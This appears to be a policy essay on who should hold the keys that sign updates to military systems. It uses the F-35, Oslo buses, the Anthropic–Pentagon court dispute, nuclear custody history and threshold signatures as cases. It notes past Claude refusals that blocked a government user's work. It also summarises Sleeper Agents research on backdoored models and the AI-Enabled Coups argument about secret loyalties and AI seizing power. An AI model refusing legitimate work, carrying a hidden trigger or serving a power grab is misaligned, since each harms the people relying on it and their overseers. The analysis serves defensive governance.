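Many allied air forces fly the F-35, an American fighter built by Lockheed Martin. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence to Ukraine, and European politicians began to ask whether Washington could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied that the aircraft had no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defence and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the idea. All three had an interest in defending the purchase, and outsiders cannot inspect the software, but nobody has published evidence that such a switch exists.

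The aircraft's dependence on the United States is much better documented. An F-35 identifies threats by comparing what its sensors detect with mission data files, which describe the radars and weapons it may meet in a particular region. Specialists prepare these files at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where some allies have their own staff in laboratories that they share. The operators also rely on an American-run computer system for maintenance and on a common pool of spare parts.

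If the United States cut off this support, foreign F-35s would still fly at first, but their threat data would become outdated, known software faults would go unfixed, and parts would run short. How long the aircraft would stay useful in combat is not public and would depend on how quickly an opponent changed its radars.

The United States depends on the vendor too. From July 2023 to July 2024 the Pentagon refused delivery of new F-35s because Lockheed had not finished the software for their upgraded computers. Nobody had sabotaged the software, but the Pentagon, the programme's most influential customer, had to wait because only Lockheed could write the code.

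In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, said that an F-35 could be "jailbroken" like an iPhone, but he did not explain how. An air force that got past the signature checks would still need people able to write the software and the threat data. Israel has gone further than most buyers by negotiating the right to add some of its own systems to its F-35s, which suggests that a buyer with enough influence can reduce its dependence on the vendor before signing the contract.

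### Oslo's Yutong buses

In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter tested them inside a mountain, where outside radio signals could not interfere, and published its findings at the end of October.

Yutong had direct access to its bus over the mobile network for software updates and diagnosis. This included access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive software over the air.

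Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever misused this access, or that anyone could steer the bus remotely. The bus's cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to China. Yutong said it followed the law wherever its buses ran and used their data for maintenance and improvement. The finding is about what the vendor could do, and much the same would apply to many connected vehicles, whatever country they come from.

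The bus and the fighter therefore pose different risks. Yutong had a working connection that let it change buses in service immediately. No one has shown that the F-35's makers have such a connection, but its operators would suffer over months if the supply of software and data stopped. Taking the signing key from the vendor would help against remote changes but do little about a supply cutoff.

Ruter kept its Yutong buses but announced local protection against unwanted access and stricter security requirements for future purchases. It also planned to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before the buses received them. Removing a bus's mobile connection would have been simpler, but it would also have stopped Yutong from repairing the software remotely. The VDL bus already couldn't be repaired remotely, which made it less exposed to interference by its maker but meant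 that fixes took longer.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The two American courts that ruled on the dispute over Claude had to consider a vendor's power over a product its customer already has. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the fullest public account of how the model reached the Pentagon, now called the Department of War.

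Since March 2025 the Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that recorded risk scores. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not affect what the model did. The contract included Anthropic's rules against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Department's systems.

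In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and offered to help the Department move to another vendor if it could not accept them. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February.

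Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. He also warned that the model might "drift", or degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic would need access to a model in service to disable it, but could have created a hidden bias during training, before the Department received the file.

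The district court found no support for the claim about access. Nobody had rebutted Anthropic's evidence that its control ended when it handed over a model. The installed model was also static, so it could not drift unless somebody replaced it.

A change to Claude Gov therefore required a complete replacement:

1. Anthropic trained a new model and supplied it to the Department or its contractor.
2. The cloud providers and the Department tested its security and evaluated it independently. They gave it prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people.
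3. Anthropic answered questions and responded to feedback, but it neither ran nor supervised the tests.
4. The new model went into operational use only after approval.

The Department and its contractors controlled installation, while Anthropic decided what each new model learned. The Department's main protection against unwelcome training was its evaluations, and the district court observed that the government never explained in the record why those evaluations would miss hidden biases.

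A possible explanation comes from Anthropic's own research. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. Analysts could extract the list of targets from the altered ASUS update, but nobody can yet read a model's weights so directly. The experiment suggests that passing an evaluation is weaker evidence for a model than an independent rebuild is for ordinary software, though it does not suggest that Claude Gov had a hidden trigger.

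Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this description. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it, and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. The Department remained free to buy AI elsewhere. Lin found the Department's fears hard to reconcile with its conduct, since Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close".

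The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September. The case arose under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that using training to build restrictions into Claude was manipulation, even with good motives. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion as calling such manipulation a "certainty", given Anthropic's policy.

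MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas's central point was that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". This seems to contradict Lin's finding in California that Anthropic could not enforce its contract by technical means. Both can be true if Lin meant the model already installed and Katsas meant what Anthropic could build into a model before delivery.

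The majority relied on past refusals by Claude and on a dispute about its use in an overseas operation, but both are weaker evidence than they first appear. The refusals described in the California order happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in the operation, but the company's chief executive told the Department that Anthropic had no objection. Still, the refusals show that restrictions learned in training can block a government user's legitimate work even when nobody intends sabotage.

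Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" follows words about sabotage and malice in the statute and should mean something similarly hostile or deceptive. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review points out that this reading might also cover a company that can cut off a service for non-payment, or a developer that can push software updates. The drone vendor in the example would fit the definition more easily than Anthropic, because it can change drones already in service. The government would still have to meet the statute's other conditions, including a finding that exclusion was necessary for national security.

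The evidence favours Anthropic on the installed model, and the government stopped arguing otherwise. The Department has a real concern about the next model, because it would be relying on a company that had openly said it would not support some lawful tasks, and the Department could not make a replacement itself. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argues that this uncertainty is unacceptable in a product on which missions depend.

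But Anthropic had disclosed its restrictions, so the Department could test for them and reject any new version. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington case, the company argued that a saboteur would have accepted the Department's terms and stayed in the supply chain. It also noted that every large language model is opaque. If another vendor promised to allow all lawful uses, there would be no dispute over terms, but the Department would still depend on how that vendor trained its model.

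The remedy is harder to defend than the concern behind it. Anthropic listed several narrower measures, such as acceptance criteria for each model, limits on which missions could use Claude, and a restriction covering only systems involved in autonomous weapons or surveillance. The majority accepted the Department's preference for a "clean break", reasoning that reviewing Claude's uses system by system would be slow, costly and uncertain. For a buyer still writing a contract, acceptance criteria are cheap by comparison. They also address the vendor's actual power, which it exercises before delivery.

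The appeals court's ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says such petitions are generally unlikely to succeed but thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

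### Excluding the vendor

The Department could remove Claude over six months because other companies sold comparable models. A government that excludes the maker of cars or drones has a harder problem, since the machines stay in use for years and keep needing security fixes.

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bars the import or sale of passenger cars if the software that connects them to outside networks or drives them automatically has a sufficient link to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, so it now applies to new cars reaching American showrooms. A ban on the related communications hardware follows with model year 2030. The rule does not cover heavy vehicles, so it would not apply to a bus like Ruter's.

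The rule makes an exception for software that existed before 17 March 2026. A carmaker may keep using such code from a Chinese supplier, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters it after that date. This spares carmakers from rewriting everything at once, but the supplier can no longer repair the code in new cars. The carmaker has to repair it itself or find another company that can, and either will need the source code. The ban does not cover cars from earlier model years.

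The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approves radio equipment for sale in the United States. On 22 December 2025 it added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List, a register of equipment it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. New models on the list cannot get the approval they need for import or sale. In January 2026 the FCC exempted some drones for a year, including those the Pentagon had already vetted. Models approved before the listing can stay on sale, and their owners can keep flying them.

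Those older models still need updates, which the listing put in doubt. Some software changes to an approved radio device need further clearance from the FCC, and FCC rules deny that clearance to equipment on the Covered List. The FCC therefore issued a waiver for updates that protect users, such as those that close security holes. The waiver was originally set to run until 1 January 2027, but the FCC has reportedly extended it to at least the start of 2029. An operator should confirm the date before planning around it.

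While the waiver lasts, the excluded vendor keeps the power that the ban was meant to remove, because it still holds the signing key. The restriction limits how many new models enter the country but leaves existing drones as exposed to their vendor as before. If the waiver lapsed and the vendor stopped sending updates, the drones would become less exposed to the vendor but more exposed to everyone else, as outsiders discovered flaws that nobody was allowed to fix.

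In the example fleet, a ban on the vendor would leave the armed service with the same choice for its 2,000 drones. It could keep accepting the vendor's updates after inspecting them, as Ruter planned to do, or it could transfer the work to another company. A transfer would require the source code, engineers who understood it, and a new trust anchor in every drone. The drones might accept that anchor only in an update signed by the vendor, so the armed service would need to get the vendor's cooperation before the ban took effect.

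## Giving the keys to the armed service or a civilian authority

An armed service that no longer trusted its vendor could sign the updates itself. In the example, it would generate a key pair, put its own trust anchor in the 2,000 drones, and keep the signing key in its own HSM. The vendor could keep writing the software, but the drones would reject anything the service had not signed. A civilian authority could hold the key in the same way. It would usually be slower and know less about the drones, but fewer people can stop a service that both commands the fleet and holds the key.

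### The case for the service

Fast updates matter most in war. If an enemy began jamming its drones' navigation signals, an armed service would want new software within a week. If the service held the key, it could sign the update at any hour without waiting for a company whose staff might be abroad or opposed to the war. Vendors do sometimes withdraw from military work. More than 3,000 Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to recognise objects in drone footage. Google did not cancel the contract but declined to seek follow-on work, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis of how the Pentagon buys AI. Even if the Pentagon had held the signing key, it would still have needed engineers to replace Google's.

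Secrecy is another reason for the armed service to hold the keys. An update can reveal what its developers know about the enemy. If an update makes drones ignore a particular decoy, anyone who examines the update learns that the decoy no longer works. Each outside body that reviews the update adds to the risk of a leak.

The service can also argue for unity of command, the principle that one chain of authority should run from the top to the units that fight. General Kenneth Nichols made this argument about atomic bombs in a 1948 memorandum, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). He warned that a function "controlled by two masters" left room for failure, more because of confusion about who should act than because of bad faith. With a drone update, for example, the service might assume that the civilian authority had rejected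 an urgent fix when it had not yet opened the file.

### What armed services know about guarding keys

Armed services have handled secret keys for as long as they have encrypted their radio traffic. In the United States, each unit that holds such keys has an account for them, and a named manager, formerly called the custodian, signs for every item in it. A central office tracks each item from production to destruction. The manager checks the inventory at set intervals, and two people sign the record when they destroy an old key.

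The most sensitive keys need more than one person at every stage. The Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for US agencies, defines "two-person integrity" in its glossary. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles the key, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. The stricter "two-person control" requires two such people to keep nuclear command material under continuous watch. Both people need to understand the task because observers can miss errors, as happened at eMudhra's key ceremony, where none of the people watching spotted the faulty script.

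The system has failed badly at least once. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling key lists to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s and continued, through people he recruited, until his arrest in 1985. One recruit, Jerry Whitworth, was a custodian of key material. Walker and his recruits photographed the lists and put them back, so inventory checks, which can detect a lost key but not a copied one, found nothing missing. The FBI learned of the spying from Walker's former wife. The services tightened their two-person rules after the case.

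Much of this experience is with traditional encryption keys, which are secrets shared by sender and receiver, so the service has to deliver a copy to every radio that uses one. A signing key can stay in one HSM, so the service's skill in distributing secrets helps little. Its habits of naming custodians, requiring witnesses and reporting possible compromises are more useful, but they do not help anyone judge whether an update is safe to sign.

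### What the service needs besides the key

An armed service that has the signing key and nothing else can only accept or refuse the vendor's updates. Each additional ability requires the vendor to provide more.

| What the service wants to do | What it needs besides the key |
|---|---|
| Refuse or delay an update | Nothing |
| Vouch for an update's contents | Source code, the exact build tools, and staff able to review both |
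| Repair a firmware fault | The same, plus test equipment and the legal right to modify the code |
| Adapt the recognition model to new terrain | Model weights, suitable images, training software and the right to retrain |
| Train a replacement model | A full training dataset, much more computing power, and specialists |

The same source code can produce a different image when built with another version of the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Without the vendor's version and settings, the service cannot tell whether a mismatch between its build and the vendor's comes from tampering or from different tools. It also needs the code for components that the vendor bought from other companies, which the vendor may have no right to hand over.

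A buyer that leaves this until later may find suppliers unwilling to cooperate, as the US military has with aircraft. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Army and Air Force lacked technical data rights for several systems already in service, as Trope recounts. The Air Force wanted its own depots to be able to maintain the C-17 transport aircraft in a national emergency, but it lacked the necessary rights, and some suppliers refused to provide the data. The GAO observed that a buyer has the most leverage early in the purchase.

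AI models add to the list. In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to acquiring intellectual property in AI systems, which advised programmes that intend to retrain a model to arrange rights to the training data, model weights and supporting documents. It classed the weights among the data that determine whether the buyer can "modify the model's behavior". A buyer that pays for AI as a service may have no direct access to the model unless the contract provides it. This would apply to the flight-planning agent in the example if the vendor ran it on its own server.

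Trope criticises the guide for not settling whether the developer, the Pentagon or a competitor would do the retraining. He gives the example of a model designed for aerial reconnaissance that its new owner retrains to identify and justify targets for a drone's missiles. The developer's contract might forbid this, but a service that held the weights and the signing key could do it without anyone else's help. Giving a service these rights makes it less dependent on its vendor, but also means the vendor can no longer block such a use by refusing to help.

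### A force that nobody has to persuade

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it within hours. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it partly credited the outcome to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

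A general who controlled the example fleet's signing key could turn the fleet against the government by sending a single update to the 1,700 drones in contact. The update might remove the boundary that keeps the drones away from the capital, delete the log of who commanded them, and make them accept commands from only one control station. To turn a human force against the government, the general would have to persuade, deceive or frighten thousands of people, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. People might also obey half-heartedly, which drones do not do unless somebody has programmed them to. The same danger arises if the country's leader controls the general.

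Moving the signing key to a civilian would change little if the drones obey any order from an authorised station, because a commander could already order them to attack. Separate custody becomes useful when the software contains limits that the commander can't override, such as a boundary around the legislature or a rule that two stations must confirm an attack. Changing those limits then requires an update signed by the civilian. For civilian custody to be effective, the service has to accept such limits and put the settings that define them under the civilian's signature. If the configuration files were unsigned, the service could change the limits without the civilian's approval.

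### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make the general case in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They are concerned with AI throughout government and the economy, of which a drone fleet is a small part. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes or keeps power needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, officials and workers, and these people can refuse.
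2. AI systems will become able to do much of their work, including fighting.
3. Governments and armed forces will adopt these systems because they are cheaper or faster, or because rivals have them.
4. Those who control the systems can determine whom they obey.
5. Existing checks rely on human staff, so they may not prevent a small group from using the systems to take power.

The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone might build a secret loyalty into the systems, which testers could miss for much the same reason they could miss the hidden trigger in Hubinger's sleeper agents. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

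The first premise has good support from the history of coups. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), an interview about the report, begins with how people stage coups without AI. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most officers try to end up on the winning side, so plotters seize the broadcasting station to make themselves look like winners. On that account, cooperation is essential but can collapse quickly. A drone fleet might only have to be over the capital by morning to make resistance look hopeless, without having to defeat the rest of the army.

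Premises 2 and 3 are forecasts, and the example fleet is far from meeting them because people still have to charge, arm and repair the drones. If each technician looked after ten drones, a plotter would need 200 technicians to keep coming to work. But technicians who did not know about the update would have no reason to stay at home, and even if they did, the drones they had prepared the day before could still fly. Human maintenance is therefore a better safeguard against a long occupation than against a one-day attack.

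The fourth premise is that the person who controls an AI system will get the loyalty he intends. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a human plotter might make it very easy for misaligned systems, whose aims differ from their makers', to take power for themselves, because he would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Even if that happened, it would not help the government he had overthrown. The argument hardly applies to a fleet with simple recognition models, since an update to the list of control stations does exactly what its author wrote.

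Another objection is that human soldiers have carried out many coups, and a machine with firm legal limits might refuse an order that frightened conscripts would obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would welcome such machines. They recommend that developers and governments adopt rules against AI systems helping with coups, test for secret loyalties, protect models from tampering, and share access to powerful systems among several parties. They want military AI to follow the law and not be under one person's control. These measures all depend on who can alter the system afterwards. If the head of the service can sign a replacement alone, careful testing of the original model gives no lasting protection.

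Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives and what the technology would permit. It is persuasive enough to justify keeping a fleet's signing key away from its sole commander, because that precaution would be much less harmful than learning from a coup that it was needed. The argument supports civilian custody in particular less strongly, since a civilian could also misuse the key.

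### Twenty years of civilian nuclear custody

The United States once put civilians in charge of its nuclear weapons. The Defense Department, which won the argument that followed, produced the official history. Wellerstein (2018) notes in a catalogue entry that the public version is heavily redacted, with many numbers and place names missing. It still includes much of the Department's correspondence with its opponents.

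The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of all atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians. The Act's supporters hoped that civilian control would encourage scientists to cooperate and make a better impression abroad. They also believed such a force belonged with civilians directly responsible to the President. The Act allowed the President to transfer weapons to the military when he thought it necessary.

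The military began asking for custody of the bombs almost at once. In November 1947 General Brereton, who chaired the committee linking the two sides, told the Commission that the forces could not be ready to use the bombs without actual custody. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the weapons too complicated for soldiers to maintain. Nichols countered in 1948 that people who would use a weapon in battle first needed experience handling, assembling and repairing it. That July, a month after the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, the Defense Secretary asked President Truman to give the military the stockpile. Truman refused for several reasons, including public policy, the close relation between custody and research, and the efficiency of the existing arrangements.

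Custody then passed from civilians to the military in stages. In 1950 Truman let the military keep bombs without their nuclear cores in Britain, on Guam and on an aircraft carrier, while the Commission held the cores in the United States. He transferred a small number of cores in 1951, and President Eisenhower approved the transfer of many more from 1953. For a while the Commission kept custody of weapons above 600 kilotons (about 40 times the Hiroshima bomb), even at military bases. Nobody could insert a core into one of these unless a Commission custodian approved and was present, which is close to requiring two signatures on an update.

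That rule did not last either. The military complained that it slowed preparations, and a practice alert in June 1955 showed serious delays in transferring weapons. In 1956 Eisenhower approved automatic transfer if a senior commander declared a defence emergency. Military officers also began to act as the Commission's custodians, first during transport and on ships, then at all the dispersed sites. By early 1959 the Defense Department had custody of every weapon outside the central reserve, and it received the rest in 1966 and 1967.

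The growth of the stockpile explains much of this. It went from about 13 bombs in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959, at sites around the world, and posting a civilian with each one would have been expensive and conspicuous. The Commission had also come to depend on the military it was meant to check. At one storage site in 1950, it had 11 staff alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded the weapons and did most of the technical work. Once the military had 1,500 trained specialists, Bradbury's objection no longer applied. By 1951, at least one commissioner considered civilian custody "an empty concept".

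The Commission's custodians even relied on military communications for their orders. A revised procedure in 1960 partly addressed this. It ended automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority to carry a secret code word. The Commission and the Defense Department chose the word together, and the Commission gave it to the custodians while the Department gave it to the Joint Chiefs and higher authorities. A custodian could therefore check that an order came from that level even though it arrived over military communications.

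### Where the comparison with warheads fails

Counting signing keys is a much weaker safeguard than counting warheads, because someone can copy a key without anything going missing, as the Walker case showed with key lists. In 1953 the Defense Secretary ordered a central accounting system that would show the location and condition of every atomic weapon in the military's custody at all times, so an inspector could discover that a weapon was missing. Unlike the Commission when it handed over a bomb, a custodian who hands over a key may still have a copy, so a new holder should normally start with a new key.

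Other differences make civilian custody easier for signing keys than it was for warheads. The military needed warheads near its aircraft because it might have only minutes to use them. A signing key can stay in one building however many drones there are and wherever they go, so the growth and dispersal that made the Commission's custody unworkable would not be a problem for a civilian key holder. Withholding a warhead would also have left a bomber unarmed, while drones waiting for a signed update could keep flying on their existing software. The delay could be serious if the enemy had just learned to jam them, but most updates can wait a few hours.

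A closer parallel emerged just as the Commission was losing. American law forbade allies to possess US nuclear weapons, so an American custodian had to guard each weapon assigned to an allied force. The official standard was that nobody should be able to get a weapon without authorisation except by "an act of force". By 1960 some allied aircraft stood on 15-minute alert with American bombs already loaded. A delegation from Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the European bases late that year, and the committee reported serious doubts about whether these arrangements complied with the law. It recommended, among other things, fitting every weapon in NATO Europe with a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents a weapon from working. President Kennedy ordered the locks for NATO weapons in June 1962.

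The lock separated possession of a weapon from the power to use it. Soldiers could guard, move and maintain a bomb that they could not detonate without a code from somebody else. According to the Department of Defense's history, the Department had won the battle for custody but was "soon to lose the war for control". Possession and control of a fleet can be separated in the same way, because a signing key is more like the code than the bomb. The service can possess, maintain and fly all 2,000 drones while somebody else holds the key that changes their limits.

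### Which civilian

The Atomic Energy Commission could not check the President, who appointed its members and could overrule them under the 1946 Act. In April 1951 its chairman, Gordon Dean, telephoned the White House after discovering that the military had asked for nuclear cores. Truman had already decided to agree by the time he saw Dean that afternoon. Civilian custody at most prevented generals from acting without the President. Generals could misuse a drone fleet in the same way, but the South Korean case began with the president, and a civilian who answered to him would have added little protection.

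Four kinds of civilian body could hold the key. The ratings below are judgements about typical arrangements, and national law could change any of them.

| Holder | Independence from the executive | Technical competence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Low: the leader appoints and dismisses its head | Moderate, often borrowed from the service | High |
| Regulator | Moderate, if its members have secure terms | High in its own field, such as aviation safety | Moderate |
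| Body answerable to the legislature | High, unless one party controls both branches | Low at first | Low to moderate |
| Court | High where judges have secure tenure | Low without its own experts | Low, except under emergency rules |

A civilian defence ministry could sign updates almost as fast as the armed service, but it shares the service's chain of command. It could refuse to sign for a rogue general, but would probably sign whatever the country's leader demanded.

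A regulator is a better key holder only if the leader can't easily remove its members. If the leader can replace them within days, the arrangement delays misuse of the key by only that long. Congress designed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work, to be independent, but in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. Fixed terms make members harder to remove only where the courts enforce them.

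The legislature is further from the leader's control, but it has to know what is happening. The Joint Committee had a legal right to full and current information about military uses of atomic energy. It complained that the Defense Department had not told it promptly about the loaded alert aircraft, and that it had to get some information by asking or from other sources. A legislative body that held a signing key would be better informed, because no update could go ahead until somebody had submitted it for signing. Constitutional law may prevent this. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not give executive powers to the head of the GAO, because Congress could remove him. Signing military software might count as an executive power.

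A special American court already authorises secret surveillance of suspected foreign agents. In an emergency, the Attorney General can let surveillance begin and apply to the court within seven days. The same rule would be riskier for updates, because a judge can order surveillance to stop, but a bad update may already have changed which instructions a drone will accept. A court could more safely approve a narrow class of urgent changes in advance, such as new navigation filters, and insist on reviewing any update that affected the drones' limits or their list of control stations.

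Whichever body held the key would need engineers who could examine an update without relying on the service or the vendor. The Atomic Energy Commission lost much of its claim to custody when the military learned to do the technical work, and a civilian key holder would begin with less expertise than the Commission had. If a legislature gave an aviation regulator the key to the example fleet but no money for its own reviewers and test drones, the regulator would be blind signing. It could still refuse an update in suspicious circumstances, such as a change to the boundary around the capital on the night of a disputed election, but only if someone had told it truthfully what the update would do.

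## Dividing the authority to sign among several holders

A fleet's owner could require several holders to approve every update instead of giving the signing key to one holder. Suppose the vendor, the service and the authority in the example each appoint three officers as custodians. The fleet's designers have to choose how many of the nine officers make a quorum, which bodies those officers must come from, and how the drones will enforce the quorum.

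### Three ways to enforce a quorum

The oldest method splits one signing key into shares. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into *n* shares so that any *m* of them recover it and *m* − 1 reveal nothing about it. For *m* = 2, the person splitting the key chooses a random straight line whose height at *x* = 0 is the key, and gives each holder one point on it.

In a toy example, the key is 7 and arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 10. Three custodians hold the shares 10, 2 and 5, which are the values of the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The first two can subtract their shares to get the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11), then subtract the slope from the first share to get the key, which is the line's value at *x* = 0 (10 − 3 = 7). One share alone is useless, because for every possible key there is a line through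 that point. A larger quorum needs a curve, *f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₘ₋₁*x*ᵐ⁻¹, where *k* is the key, *m* is the number of shares required and the other coefficients are random.

To sign an update, the custodians must combine *m* shares on one machine, which then contains the whole key. Anyone who controls that machine then can copy the key and sign alone from then on. The machine that split the key carries the same risk. The method is therefore better suited to a backup copy that custodians rarely open than to a key that signs updates every month.

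With threshold signatures, the custodians never put their shares together. Each uses a share to compute part of a signature, and the parts add up to a complete one. FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published in 2020, does this for Schnorr signatures, whose main component is a number *s* = *r* + *c* × *k*. Here *k* is the signing key, *r* is a random number used only once, and *c* is a hash that depends on the message. Under Shamir's method, *k* is a weighted sum of the shares *k*ᵢ, with weights *w*ᵢ that anyone can calculate. Custodian *i* can therefore choose a random *r*ᵢ and send *s*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *c* × *w*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ. The *s*ᵢ add up to a valid *s*, in which *r* is the sum of the *r*ᵢ, without anyone seeing *k*. FROST adds protection against attackers who exploit several signings running at once.

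The custodians can generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists anywhere. They can also replace all the shares without changing the key, so the drones, including the 300 out of contact, keep the same trust anchor. A thief cannot combine shares stolen before the replacement with shares stolen after it.

The simplest method gives each custodian a separate key pair. The drone stores all *n* public keys and the number *m*, and accepts an update that carries valid signatures from at least *m* different keys. It must count keys rather than signatures, or one officer could reach *m* alone by signing repeatedly. The custodians share no secret, so they can use different HSMs and different software, which protects them against a fault like the one in eMudhra's script.

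| Method | Who can steal the power to sign | Does the update show who approved it? | Cost to the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split key, reassembled to sign | A thief with *m* shares, or with access to the one machine that reassembles them | No | One public key, one signature |
| Threshold signature | A thief with *m* shares | No | One public key, one signature |
| Separate signatures, counted by the drone | A thief with *m* keys | Yes | *n* public keys, at least *m* signatures |

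The drone's extra work in the last row is modest. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) point out in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* that a plain list of signatures grows in proportion to the number of signers. Six signatures of 64 bytes each take 384 bytes, and nine public keys of 32 bytes each take 288. A firmware image is often thousands of times larger. The extra data matters mainly for a chip whose permanent memory has room for only one key, or for a radio link that carries a few bytes at a time.

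Separate signatures are also more useful to an investigator, who can tell from the file which keys approved a harmful update. Custodians who use threshold signatures can log who took part, but the investigator then has to trust whoever kept the log.

Separate signatures also make it easier to prepare for quantum computers, which could one day derive today's signing keys from their public keys. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a preprint from a company that develops custody systems for digital assets, reports that threshold versions of one new family of signatures are still in research, and that those of the family built from hash functions are too resource-intensive to be practical. With separate signatures, each custodian just registers a new key. Porechna also notes that ordinary HSMs can produce separate signatures but do not perform the partial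 calculations that threshold signing needs. The new signatures are bigger (3,309 bytes in one standard version), but six would take only about 20 kilobytes, which is small compared with a firmware image.

*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) describes a threshold scheme for small devices that is secure against unlimited computing power. Its example is a search-and-rescue drone fleet with several controllers. Checking a signature on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, takes about 150 milliseconds according to the abstract, and 2 seconds in the worst case according to the introduction. Either would be acceptable for an occasional update. A greater difficulty is that each drone has to store secret checking material in advance, usually for one-time use. An enemy who captured drones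 could extract some of this material, but would gain nothing from extracting a public key.

Some organisations keep a single master key in a hardware security module (HSM) and program it to sign only after enough officers approve. The drone again receives only one signature, so it cannot verify that any officer approved the update. Anyone who can change the HSM's programming can remove the approval requirement. For a fleet whose key holders distrust one another, separate signatures are the better default because each drone can check that enough holders have signed.

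### The Update Framework's four roles

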